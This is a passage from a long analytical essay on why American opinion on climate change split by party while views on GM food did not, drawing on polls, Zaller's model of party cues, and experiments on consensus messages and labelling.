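The IPCC was most useful to governments that already had some reason to act. Its first assessment gave negotiators an agreed starting point for the 1992 convention, and its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming led directly to the advice behind Britain's net zero target. In the United States, the EPA relied heavily on IPCC and American assessments for its 2009 endangerment finding. Industry groups and several states argued in court that the agency should have judged the science for itself. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, writing that the EPA was "not required to re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it faced a scientific question. The reviewed assessments also made the finding much harder to attack on its facts, as the EPA itself discovered when it tried in 2025.

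Informed governments did not always act. After rejecting the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, George W. Bush's administration asked the National Academies to check the IPCC's conclusions. The Academies' committee largely endorsed those conclusions, but Bush still opposed the treaty, citing its cost to the economy and its exemption for developing countries. The assessment had served its purpose, because his remaining objections were about policy.

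There is much less evidence that the reports persuaded voters. The IPCC writes for governments, few other people read its reports, and its rules forbid it to recommend policies. Most people hear about its findings from journalists and politicians, who choose what to pass on. Governments must also agree on its summaries, which slows the IPCC down and can make the summaries cautious, but makes them harder for those governments to disown later. The 2007 report wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and this rare factual error got far more attention than most of the report's correct statements.

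Blaming the IPCC for American opinion would be unfair, though. British politicians and voters had the same IPCC reports, and nearly every MP who voted in 2008 supported the climate law. French drivers mostly believed the reports and still blocked the roads. Nobody knows how opinion would have developed without the IPCC, but people's views of politicians and of the cost of climate policies seem to have mattered more than how well scientists had summarized the evidence.

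The panel also depends on governments wanting its advice. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and the 1992 convention. American scientists can still write for the panel because a group of universities began nominating authors in 2025, when the federal government stopped taking part.

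## Polls over time: climate belief split by party and GM food belief did not

In 2001, most Republicans and most Democrats thought people were causing global warming. By March 2026, nine in ten Democrats thought so, but fewer than three in ten Republicans did. Americans' views of GM food grew more negative in the late 2010s, but pollsters who compared Republicans and Democrats in that decade found almost no difference between them.

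### Gallup's question since 2001

Gallup, an American polling company, asks whether the Earth's temperature is rising more because of pollution from human activities or because of natural changes in the environment. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* gives the answers by party for 2001 and 2026. In 2001, 72% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 52% of Republicans chose human activities. In 2026 the shares were 90%, 65% and 28%. The party gap was therefore

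2001: 72 − 52 = 20 points

2026: 90 − 28 = 62 points.

The gap between Republicans and Democrats in climate belief grew by 42 points in 25 years. Belief fell 24 points among Republicans and rose 18 points among Democrats.

Gallup has also asked whether the effects of global warming have already begun. In 1997, a little under half of each party said yes. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and two in five Republicans did, and in 2026 the figures were 82% and 28%. The gap between the parties grew by roughly 35 points in the first eleven years and by about 20 in the next eighteen. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, tracked the widening gap through Barack Obama's presidency.

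The share of all adults blaming human activities rose slightly overall, from about 61% in 2001 to 64% in 2026, though it fell to 50% in 2010 and reached 68% in 2017. The 2001 figure is an estimate that assumes Democrats, independents and Republicans were roughly equal in number. The national share changed so little over the 25 years because the two parties moved in opposite directions.

Worry followed a similar pattern. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans told Gallup they worried a great deal about climate change. Since 2017, the averages have been 69% and 11%. In 2026, only 6% of Republicans gave that answer, the lowest share Gallup has recorded.

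### Where the climate gap is widest

Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports a survey of 3,524 adults, also from March 2026. In it, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity, a gap of 54 points. The gap has been at least 46 points in every survey since the series began in 2016, so most of the polarization happened before then.

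Among all adults, 48% blamed human activity, 16 points fewer than in Gallup's poll that month. The wording explains much of the difference. Gallup offers a choice of two causes. Pew Research Center's question, which Branch quotes in full in *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*, also lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming. In that poll, 12% chose this answer and another 17% were not sure. The pollsters also define the parties differently. Gallup reports independents separately, while Pew counts those who lean towards a party as members of it.

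The partisan gap is smaller on the question of whether the planet is warming at all. In Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025), just over half of Republicans said there was solid evidence of rising temperatures. The measured gap between the parties on climate change therefore depends on which question is used.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
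|---|---|---|---|
| There is solid evidence of rising temperatures (Muhlenberg College, 2025) | 94% | 52% | +42 |
| Warming is mostly due to human activity (Pew Research Center, 2026) | 75% | 21% | +54 |
| Its effects have already begun (Gallup, 2026) | 82% | 28% | +54 |
| It will threaten my way of life (Gallup, 2026) | 68% | 12% | +56 |
| Human pollution is the main cause (Gallup, 2026) | 90% | 28% | +62 |

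Education and age also matter, but each in only one party. Among Democrats, Pew Research Center found that 90% of those with a postgraduate degree blamed human activity for warming, compared with 63% of those with a high school education or less. Among Republicans, the share was around one in five at every level of education. The party gap was about 43 points among the least educated adults and about 70 among the most educated. Among Republicans with a postgraduate degree, 48% attributed warming to natural patterns, compared with 29% of those with the least schooling.

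Age made no difference among Democrats. Among Republicans, about four in ten of those under 30 blamed human activity, compared with 8% of those 65 or over. If young Republicans keep this view as they get older, the gap between the parties may narrow, but people's politics can change a lot between 25 and 65.

### Falling support for GM food in Europe

The longest series on GM food comes from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* reports interviews with 30,800 people in 32 countries and compares their answers with those from four earlier waves. Interviewers asked whether people agreed that GM food should be encouraged. The figures below exclude people with no opinion.

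| Agree that GM food should be encouraged | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66% | 58% | 61% | 53% | 35% |
| Netherlands | 59% | 53% | 52% | 27% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 46% | 35% | 44% |
| Greece | 49% | 21% | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| Germany | 47% | 42% | 40% | 22% | 22% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Denmark | 33% | 33% | 35% | 31% | 32% |
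| Austria | 22% | 26% | 33% | 24% | 23% |
| Simple average of the 15 older EU members | 50% | 39% | 42% | 32% | 28% |

(The average counts every country equally, so Luxembourg affects it as much as Germany does.) Across the whole EU in 2010, 27% of people with an opinion supported GM food and 73% opposed it. No country had a majority in favour.

Support for GM food in Greece lost most of its ground within three years, while Danes and Austrians started out sceptical and hardly changed. British support in 2010 was more than four times as high as Greek support. The European Commission noted that people tended to be more favourable in countries where farmers grew GM crops and less favourable in countries with bans. Hungary and Romania were exceptions, since support was fairly high in Hungary despite a ban and low in Romania even though farmers grew the crops. Comparing countries can't show whether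 familiarity makes people more accepting or governments ban what their voters already dislike.

Support recovered slightly in 2002, while the EU was approving no new GM crops, and fell again by 2005, after the EU had introduced strict labelling and resumed approvals. The argument that strict rules make people more afraid fits this later drop better than the equally large drop before 1999.

Views on safety distinguished supporters from opponents more than anything else the survey measured. Doubts about benefits, fairness and naturalness had separate but smaller effects. Support also depended on the details of the product. Interviewers described two ways of making apples resist disease, so that growers would need less pesticide. 33% thought the technique should be encouraged when the gene came from another species, such as a bacterium, compared with 55% when it came from a wild apple. The EU's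 2026 regulation on gene editing makes a similar distinction.

Later EU surveys have used other questions. A 2019 Eurobarometer for EFSA asked people to pick the food topics that concerned them most. About 27% picked GM ingredients, well below the shares who picked antibiotic residues in meat and pesticide residues. A 2010 survey for the same agency asked about each hazard separately, and 66% said they were worried about GM organisms in food. Having to choose from a list lowers the figure for every item, so fear of GM food has probably fallen by much less than the difference between these two figures.

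### American doubts about GM food in both parties

US polls on GM food cover a shorter period, but they break the answers down by party. Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion About Food* analyses the August 2014 survey in which 57% of adults called GM food unsafe. It found no statistically significant difference between Republicans and Democrats, or between liberals and conservatives. Among women, 28% thought the food safe, compared with 47% of men. Among people who knew more about science, 48% called it safe and 47% unsafe, while among those who knew less, 26% called it safe and 66% unsafe.

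Two years later, Pew Research Center asked whether GM foods were worse for people's health than other foods. About 40% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said they were. The gap between the parties on climate was about 50 points.

Americans became more suspicious of GM food soon afterwards. The share of adults who thought it was worse for health rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018, according to Courthouse News, almost entirely because of people who knew little about science. Among those who knew a lot, the share rose one point, to 38%. Among all adults, it was 51% in October 2019, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020), which reprinted Pew Research Center's figures.

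The parties did differ on a closely related question. In the 2014 survey, 39% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats thought it safe to eat food grown with pesticides. Most people in both parties disagreed, so the 16-point gap was modest, but it shows that some views on food already differed by party.

### Raw milk, Tylenol and a weedkiller

American food politics changed in 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary. He had supported Donald Trump in the 2024 election and leads the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) movement, which campaigns against vaccines it considers unsafe, food additives and pesticides. Many people had seen suspicion of industrial food as left-wing, but now a senior member of a Republican government was promoting it.

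Some health beliefs do now follow party. Viskupič, Wiltse and colleagues (2026), in *Party identification and public attitudes toward raw milk, water fluoridation, and acetaminophen*, surveyed 2,135 adults in September and October 2025. They placed each person on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican and controlled for education, age and other characteristics. Each step towards the Republican end multiplied the odds of a more favourable answer on raw milk's safety by 1.157. Over the scale's six steps, that makes a strong Republican's odds about 2.4 times a strong Democrat's. For the belief that taking acetaminophen (Tylenol) in pregnancy causes autism, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 4.2.

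Trump and Kennedy had suggested a link between Tylenol and autism at a press conference on 22 September, three days before the survey began. A party cue is the obvious explanation for the larger ratio, but the researchers had not surveyed the same people beforehand, so they could not measure how much the press conference changed opinions. The evidence on fluoride is mixed. Republicans were more likely to support banning it from tap water, but no more likely to think fluoridated water unsafe after controlling for the other factors.

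The closest recent evidence on GM crops is a poll about glyphosate, the weedkiller that many of them tolerate. In April 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 70% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats favoured banning it on American crops, and about half of each party thought it caused cancer. Two months earlier Trump had signed an order to protect glyphosate production, which angered many MAHA activists. Kennedy defended the order but repeated that the chemical was dangerous. Republican voters who followed the argument heard both positions from their own side. But few had followed it, since 83% of adults had heard little or nothing about glyphosate in recent months.

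Neither party has a clear lead on the subject yet. In a KFF poll, also from April 2026, 31% of voters said they trusted the Democrats on the safety of food additives and pesticides, 27% the Republicans and 31% neither. Phillips (2025), in *As Harvest Season Meets Holiday Tables*, reports that 20% of Americans viewed biotechnology in food production favourably and 37% unfavourably, but gives no figures by party. The parties agreed on GM food in 2016 and may not agree now, but two-thirds support for a glyphosate ban in both parties makes a large split unlikely so far.

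GM food may be most likely to divide the parties if it becomes linked to climate change. According to Purdue University's *Most consumers lack familiarity with U.S. farm bill now under consideration*, 70% of liberal consumers believed that eating less meat was better for the environment, compared with 31% of conservatives. Most liberals and most conservatives thought local food was better for the environment. If politicians began promoting GM crops mainly as a climate policy, conservatives who had never objected to the crops might begin to oppose them.

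### Zaller's model of opinion change

The American political scientist John Zaller offered an influential explanation of why some subjects divide the parties' voters in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that a political message changes someone's mind only if that person both hears it and accepts it:

chance of being persuaded = chance of hearing the message × chance of accepting it once heard.

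People who follow politics hear more messages and are better at recognizing which side a message comes from, so they accept more from their own side and reject more from the other. People who pay little attention hear few messages but are less selective about which ones they accept.

Suppose, for example, that Democratic leaders say people are warming the planet and Republican leaders say the science is in doubt. Suppose also that attentive voters have an 80% chance of hearing each message and inattentive voters have a 20% chance.

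| | Hears each message | Accepts own party's | Accepts other party's | Own party persuades | Other party persuades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive voter | 80% | 90% | 10% | 72% | 8% |
| Inattentive voter | 20% | 60% | 40% | 12% | 8% |

In a hypothetical group of 100 attentive Democrats, 50 believe in human-caused warming at the start and 50 don't. Democratic leaders persuade 72% of the doubters, which adds 36 believers. Republican leaders persuade 8% of the original believers to stop believing, which removes 4 and leaves 82. Among 100 attentive Republicans the effects are reversed, leaving 18 believers, so the party gap is 64 points. Among inattentive voters, 52 of 100 Democrats and 48 of 100 Republicans end up believing, a gap of 4 points.

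If leaders of both parties instead say that people are warming the planet, nobody hears a contrary message from their own side. Belief then rises to 86 in 100 among attentive voters and 56 in 100 among inattentive ones, whichever party they support.

The model also suggests that campaigns trying to win over the other side's supporters may do best with people who watch some news but not much. Someone who pays moderate attention might have a 50% chance of hearing the other party's message and a 30% chance of accepting it if they hear it. That makes a 15% chance of persuasion, nearly twice the figure for attentive or inattentive voters.

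Polls on climate change largely fit the case in which leaders disagree. In 2026 the party gap was widest among the most educated, who on average follow politics more closely. The political scientist Michael Tesler had found a similar pattern in graphs that appeared in The Monkey Cage's *You Want More Epistemic Closure* (2011), with better-educated liberals and conservatives further apart on global warming than less educated ones. The fit is imperfect, though. In the simple version above, educated Republicans should believe less than other Republicans, but in 2026 they believed about as much. They may also hear more from scientists, which would push them toward belief.

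GM food looks more like the case without party conflict. People who knew more about science were more likely to think it safe, whatever their party. The model's explanation is that national politicians seldom argued about GM food, so voters had no party cue to accept or reject. The model also explains why news coverage of glyphosate did not divide the parties in 2026, since most people had not heard about it.

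### Politicians divided before voters did

Zaller's model can explain the climate split only if party leaders disagreed publicly before their voters did. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, reviews the evidence that they did. In 1990 Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act with large majorities from both parties. Mitch McConnell, later the Republican leader in the Senate, voted for the amendments, and Jim Inhofe, a Republican congressman from Oklahoma, co-sponsored them. During the fight over the Kyoto Protocol, conservatives attacked the cost of cutting emissions and the science behind it. By 2013 the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scores politicians on their votes, scored the average Democrat in Congress over 70 points higher than the average Republican.

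In February 2015 Inhofe, by then chairman of the Senate's environment committee, threw a snowball across the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. This was not strictly a change of position, because the 1990 amendments dealt with acid rain, smog and the ozone layer. A Gallup poll soon afterwards found that 89% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected to see global warming's effects in their lifetimes. Guber argues that climate change had turned from a "hard" subject, on which people need technical knowledge to form a view, into an "easy" one, on which they react out of habit and loyalty.

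One of the few studies to measure the split as it happened comes closer to showing cause and effect. In the autumn of 1997, the Clinton administration campaigned for a climate treaty in the weeks before the Kyoto conference, and its opponents campaigned against one. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans just before the campaign and others just after it. Overall opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart.

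### Voters who reacted against the other party

People can form a view by opposing a politician they dislike as well as by following one they trust. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who later campaigned for climate action, said that in the 1990s he had dismissed climate change without looking into the science. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) quote his reason: "Al Gore was for it, and therefore I was against it."

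In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested whether many Republicans had reacted in the same way. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism for each year from 1986 to 2014 and for each quarter from 2001 to 2014. They then used software to search news coverage from the same period for things that might have changed people's minds, including statements by Democratic and Republican politicians. Scepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with cues from party leaders, and most strongly with cues from Democrats. The researchers argue that Democratic cues came first and Republican scepticism followed as a backlash.

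They also ran an experiment, because two trends can move together without one causing the other. They recruited about 3,000 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and varied which party cues each person saw. The results supported the idea that people take cues from the party they oppose. Unlike a poll, the experiment can isolate the effect of a cue, but people on that site are not typical of Republican voters, and their reactions right after reading a cue may not last.

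By speaking up about a real danger, Democrats may have made some Republicans doubt it, which suggests that who delivers a climate message can matter as much as its content. That doesn't mean Democrats should have kept quiet. They won over many people in their own party and many independents, and overall belief in 2026 was well above its 2010 low.

*The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) found that party cues as they appear in real news reports barely changed most people's views on policy. This is a reason for caution about any experiment with cues, because artificial cues may be stronger or clearer than those people meet in daily life. But Americans have heard politicians argue about climate change for thirty years, and small effects could add up.

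### Why evolution makes a useful comparison

Many American conservatives also reject human evolution, on which scientists agree at least as firmly. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives doubt evolution and global warming for different reasons, which suggests that a general distrust of science does not explain both. Conservatives who took in more political news were much more likely to doubt global warming, and news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubt. It made no difference to their views on evolution. People who learn about evolution at church or from their parents can form a view of it without guidance from politicians.

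Tesler also found that in the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a dispute between the parties, conservatives who followed politics were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. The United States was the only country in the study where interest in politics predicted both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals. A national survey experiment suggested that Americans would be less sceptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would make no such difference.

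The reversal since the 1990s is the most persuasive of these results. Conservatives had much the same values in 1995 as in 2015, so values alone cannot explain why attentive conservatives went from trusting scientists to doubting them. News habits are harder to interpret, because people choose what to watch. A conservative who already doubts global warming may prefer channels that air similar views, and would then look in the data like someone the news had made sceptical.

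### Paid-for doubt

Other researchers put more weight on the companies and foundations that funded climate doubt. These funders' own documents show that they meant to persuade the public. In 2016 the sociologist Justin Farrell published the best-known statistical evidence, an analysis of more than 40,000 texts produced between 1993 and 2013 by 164 organizations opposed to climate action. Organizations with corporate funding were more likely to have written texts that polarized the issue, and their themes changed over time in ways that other groups' themes did not.

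Farrell measured what organizations wrote, but most voters never read a think tank's report and would have heard these arguments mainly from journalists and politicians. In a 2018 study of news coverage, Merkley and Stecula found politicians far more prominent in climate stories than organized sceptics. This makes it less likely that paid doubters persuaded voters directly, though they may still have supplied politicians with arguments or rewarded politicians who used them.

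The timing is a problem for the simplest version of the theory. Companies began their campaigns around 1989, yet in the 1990s attentive conservatives still trusted climate scientists more than liberals did. In 1997 Republicans and Democrats gave Gallup almost the same answers about the effects of warming. Advertisements that cast doubt on the science also reached Democrats, who did not become more sceptical over the following decades. The companies' money may have been essential, but something else must explain why their message persuaded Republicans and not Democrats.

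Companies spent heavily to defeat GM food labelling laws in several states, yet the parties' views of the food's safety stayed almost identical. But these campaigns were much shorter than those over climate, and the sponsors had no reason to appeal to only one party because they wanted voters in both to reject the labels.

### Disliking the proposed solutions

A third explanation is that people who dislike the solution to a problem have a reason to doubt that the problem exists. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in 2014. Cutting emissions seemed to require taxes, regulations and an international treaty, all of which American conservatives tend to dislike.

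In one of their experiments, people read about climate change and a proposed response, either government regulation or free-market technology, and then said whether they agreed with scientists' forecast of how much temperatures would rise. Among Republicans, 55% agreed when the response was free-market technology but only 22% when it was regulation, even though the response had no bearing on whether the forecast was right. Democrats' answers did not depend on the proposed response. The samples were small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

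Solution aversion could explain why Republican politicians were receptive to doubt about the science after Kyoto made the costs concrete. It explains other countries less well. British Conservatives also disliked taxes, yet nearly all of their MPs who voted on the Climate Change Act in 2008 supported it. Guber cites research that describes the Republican Party as an "anomaly" among conservative parties for its denial of climate change.

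In 2014, Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to call GM food safe, even though the usual remedies were labels and bans, so dislike of regulation was not enough on its own to split the parties. Pesticides fit the theory better, because Republicans were 16 points more likely to think food grown with them was safe. However, solution aversion may appear only when the solution is expensive. Most voters would hardly have noticed the cost of a GM label, while a serious carbon tax would have raised what they paid for petrol and heating.

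### What the time series cannot separate

The three explanations predict similar histories. In 1997 Democrats promoted a treaty, industry paid for advertisements against it, and Americans learned that addressing climate change might be expensive. In 2009 House Democrats passed a cap-and-trade bill while opposition groups campaigned against it. A rise in scepticism after either event could come from dislike of Democrats, doubt spread by paid campaigns, or fear of higher costs.

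Statistics can sometimes separate causes that rose and fell at different times, but the climate series are short. Merkley and Stecula had 29 yearly readings or 56 quarterly ones, and several of the possible causes moved together. The recession is another possible cause. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued in 2012 that it explained much of the drop in public concern after 2008, and Gallup's low of 50% in 2010 is consistent with that. Weather matters too. Gallup found that worry rose by at least five points in 2012, 2016 and 2017, all years in which most Americans reported an unusually warm winter. But Trump also ran for president in 2016 and took office in 2017, so the polls alone can't show how much of the rise in those two years was due to the weather and how much to Trump.

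Adding more variables to the model could make the answer worse. Suppose companies paid for think-tank reports, Republican politicians repeated them and voters believed the politicians. A model that held politicians' statements constant would then show that the money had little effect, because those statements were how the money influenced voters. Politicians may also follow voters. A senator who sees supporters losing interest in climate change has a reason to change position before the shift fully appears in polls, so the senator's statement will seem to have caused the shift.

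Together with the polls, the experiments and the comparison with evolution make party cues the best-supported explanation of how the split reached voters. It is less certain why Republican leaders adopted doubt about climate change. The industry's money and dislike of regulation are both plausible reasons, and they may well have reinforced each other, since politicians who already oppose taxes are more receptive to a company's argument against a carbon tax.

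Gallup and the other pollsters also interview a new sample each time, or report each year's totals, so their trends do not show which individuals changed. Since 2001, some Republicans who believed in human-caused warming have stopped believing in it, and others have stopped being Republicans. Both changes lower the share of Republicans who believe in it, and pollsters would have to question the same people throughout to measure how much each contributed.

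## Experiments on trust: consensus messages, labels and knowledge

To find out what changes people's minds, researchers give a fact or an argument to a randomly chosen group and compare their answers with those of people who got nothing. These experiments have found no easy way to close the gap between public and expert opinion on GM food or climate change. People who hear that scientists agree soon correct their estimate of how many do, but their own beliefs change much less, and their support for policies hardly changes.

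### Knowing less and feeling sure

Scientists often assume that people reject their conclusions because they know too little science, and on GM food that is partly right. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), Fernbach, Light and colleagues asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then gave them a science quiz of 15 true-or-false statements, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms". Stronger opponents scored lower on the quiz but rated their own understanding of GM food higher.

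The differences were modest. On a quiz scored from −45 to +45, scores were on average 1.35 points lower for each step up a seven-point scale of opposition, so the most extreme opponents scored about 8 points below people with no objection. They rated their own understanding about 1.6 points higher on a scale of one to seven. The quiz also covered general science and genetics, and someone can know a great deal about seed patents or weedkillers without knowing the size of an electron.

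The team found the same overconfidence in samples of about 500 people each from France, Germany and the United States. Of the three, only the American sample showed a clear fall in knowledge as opposition rose, though the same pattern appeared in 20 of the 25 countries in a 2005 EU survey. A separate sample of 499 Americans showed no significant link overall between knowledge and rejecting climate science. Liberals and moderates who knew less were more likely to doubt climate science, as with GM food, but conservatives showed no such pattern.

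A British survey, *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, found that strong supporters of genetics, like strong opponents, felt sure they understood it, but only the supporters were right. This may explain why, in *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, people who felt well informed about GM food were more likely to call it safe, the reverse of what Fernbach and colleagues found. If confidence is high at both extremes, the overall trend depends on how many keen supporters are in the sample.

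People who know more science can disagree more about climate change. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of science and skill with numbers. They grouped people by values rather than party. "Hierarchical individualists", who accept social ranks and dislike government interference, rated the risk at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who hold the opposite values, rated it at 7.4. As test scores rose, concern rose slightly among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among the hierarchical group (−0.12).

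These correlations are tiny. Squaring them shows that test scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in concern in one group and about 1.4% in the other. Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project calculated that, overall, people who were less worried about the climate answered 12.6 of 22 questions correctly and people who were more worried answered 12.3. Knowledge did little to widen the divide. More importantly for anyone who hopes that science lessons will settle the dispute, it did nothing to close it.

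Kahan and colleagues suggest that people gain more from agreeing with their friends than from being right. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change may lose friends, but his opinion has no measurable effect on the climate. People who reason well may be better at finding arguments for what their group already believes. The survey did not test this explanation, and the researchers called for experiments that would.

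### Dread, unfamiliarity and disgust

Experts and the public also judge risk by different standards. In a 1979 study, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and 15 professional risk assessors to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power first, while the professionals ranked it twentieth. The professionals' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each activity or technology caused in a year, and the public's ratings followed it much less closely.

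In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that people's ratings of 81 hazards reflected two broad qualities. The first, dread, was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic or unfair. The second, unfamiliarity, was high for hazards that were new, invisible or slow to do harm. Genetic engineering scored high on unfamiliarity, so people could find it alarming without believing it had hurt anyone.

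Slovic's approach is better for comparing hazards than for comparing people, because he mostly worked with each hazard's average rating, which hides differences between individuals. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg calculated in 2000 that dread and unfamiliarity explained only about a fifth of the variation between individuals, and argued that a sense of "tampering with nature" also mattered. Familiarity also cannot explain why Democrats and Republicans who live through the same summers disagree about the climate.

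Some people say their objection does not depend on risk. In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott et al. (2016) analysed the answers of 859 American adults. Among those who answered consistently, 64% opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and 71% of these opponents wanted a ban "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". These "absolute" opponents rated their disgust at the thought of someone eating GM food at 5.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters. The same psychologists surveyed 1,599 people in three countries for *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin), and 93% of French opponents and 87% of German opponents said that the consequences would not change their view.

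Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the American data and came close to the opposite conclusion. Even among absolute opponents, support for restrictions depended mainly on how risky they thought GM food was (coefficient 0.56), and disgust made no significant difference (0.08). Gray and Schein argue that someone who thinks GM food causes cancer cannot seriously imagine a version with great benefits and hardly any risk, so agreeing to a ban "no matter how great the benefits" reveals little. The original team rejected this. Other critics have since argued that the team's questionnaire measured the wrong kind of disgust, and that GM food mostly arouses worry and suspicion.

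The critics' case seems stronger to me. In a later study by Fernbach and colleagues, three of whom had also written the paper on absolute opposition, 73% of people with doubts about GM food gave safety or health as their main reason, and extreme opponents were more likely to do so than moderate ones. Moral dislike may still come first and make people see dangers, which a survey taken at one moment cannot rule out. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, a 2019 conference talk by the psychologists behind the original study, reported that moral opposition responds to moral counterarguments. If so, even opponents who call themselves immovable can change their minds, though a list of safety studies may be the wrong way to persuade them.

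### Telling people that scientists agree

The best-known defence of consensus messages is the "gateway belief" model, which Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested in 2015 on 1,104 Americans. According to the model, people who learn that scientists agree humans are warming the planet become more likely to accept it themselves, then worry more, and then give more support to action. After being told that 97% of climate scientists agree, participants raised their average estimate of the agreement from about 67% to 80%. Their belief, worry and support for action also rose, but by much less.

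Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and found that people who had read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their own beliefs about climate change or in their support for action. The original team had relied on a chain of statistical links between the message and support for policy, which can look convincing even when the message barely affects support. Van der Linden's team replied with a study of 6,301 Americans, large enough to detect small effects. The message again had a large effect on estimates of the consensus and small effects on the beliefs those estimates were supposed to change.

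The broadest test came in 2024, when Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues gave consensus messages to 10,527 people in 27 countries. They reported effects as Cohen's *d*, which allows researchers to compare answers given on different scales:

*d* = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, *d* also shows where the average reader of the message would rank among people who had not read it. With no effect, that reader would rank above 50% of them.

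| What the 97% message changed | *d* | Average reader ranks above |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% of the control group |
| Own beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |

The consensus message did not directly increase support for public action, but it also did not widen the divide between left and right, as some critics had feared. A second version, which added that most climate scientists also call climate change a crisis, worked no better. The samples came from online panels and did not represent each country's population.

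Experiments with consensus messages about GM food have had mixed results. In 2018 John Kerr and Marc Wilson of Victoria University of Wellington found that such messages changed what people thought scientists believed about GM food and climate change, and that people's own beliefs shifted accordingly. In 2019 Asheley Landrum, William Hallman and Kathleen Hall Jamieson showed people messages that supported or questioned the consensus on GM safety. Readers thought the supporting messages made stronger arguments, but were no less concerned about GM food afterwards. Their prior views were the best predictor of their answers.

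Teaching people why a consensus matters may help. In 2021 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 1,500 Americans who held false beliefs. Some learned what a scientific consensus is and how to recognize one before they read a news article reporting the consensus. This corrected more false beliefs about GM food than the article alone. It did not seem to work for climate change, which fits the evidence that climate beliefs depend more on party. Van Stekelenburg's team later combined 43 experiments on contested science and found an average effect of 0.55 on estimates of the consensus and 0.12 on factual beliefs, much the same pattern as in the 27 countries.

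People may also start from their own beliefs and assume that scientists share them. *The (im-)moral scientist?*, a small study, found that participants' own opinions on climate change, vaccines, GM food and evolution all predicted what they thought scientists believed. Kerr and Wilson followed New Zealanders over time and found that people's estimates of the scientific consensus on climate change did not predict their later beliefs. These observational studies don't refute the experiments, but they suggest that correcting someone's estimate of the consensus won't always change their belief.

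Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes. In 2022 Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested how long such effects last by showing Americans articles about climate change and questioning them again over several weeks. News reports about the science made people's beliefs more accurate at first, but the gains soon faded, and opinion pieces by sceptics helped to undo them. The articles contained more information than a consensus message, so the effect of a single sentence about 97% of scientists is unlikely to last longer. Such messages cost almost nothing, so even a small effect is worth having, but a government would have to keep repeating them while other people repeated the opposite.

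### Labels in Vermont

Many scientists and food companies opposed compulsory labels on GM food because they expected shoppers to read them as warnings, even though the labels contained no argument about safety. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk tested this expectation using Vermont's short-lived labelling law of 2016. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018), they found that opposition to GM food in Vermont fell after labels appeared, and estimated that labelling had reduced it by 19%.

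A simple comparison of Vermont before and after the law could mislead, because something else might have changed opinion across the country at the same time. The study therefore also used national survey data, with 7,871 responses in all. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in the place with the new policy:

effect = (Vermont after − Vermont before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before).

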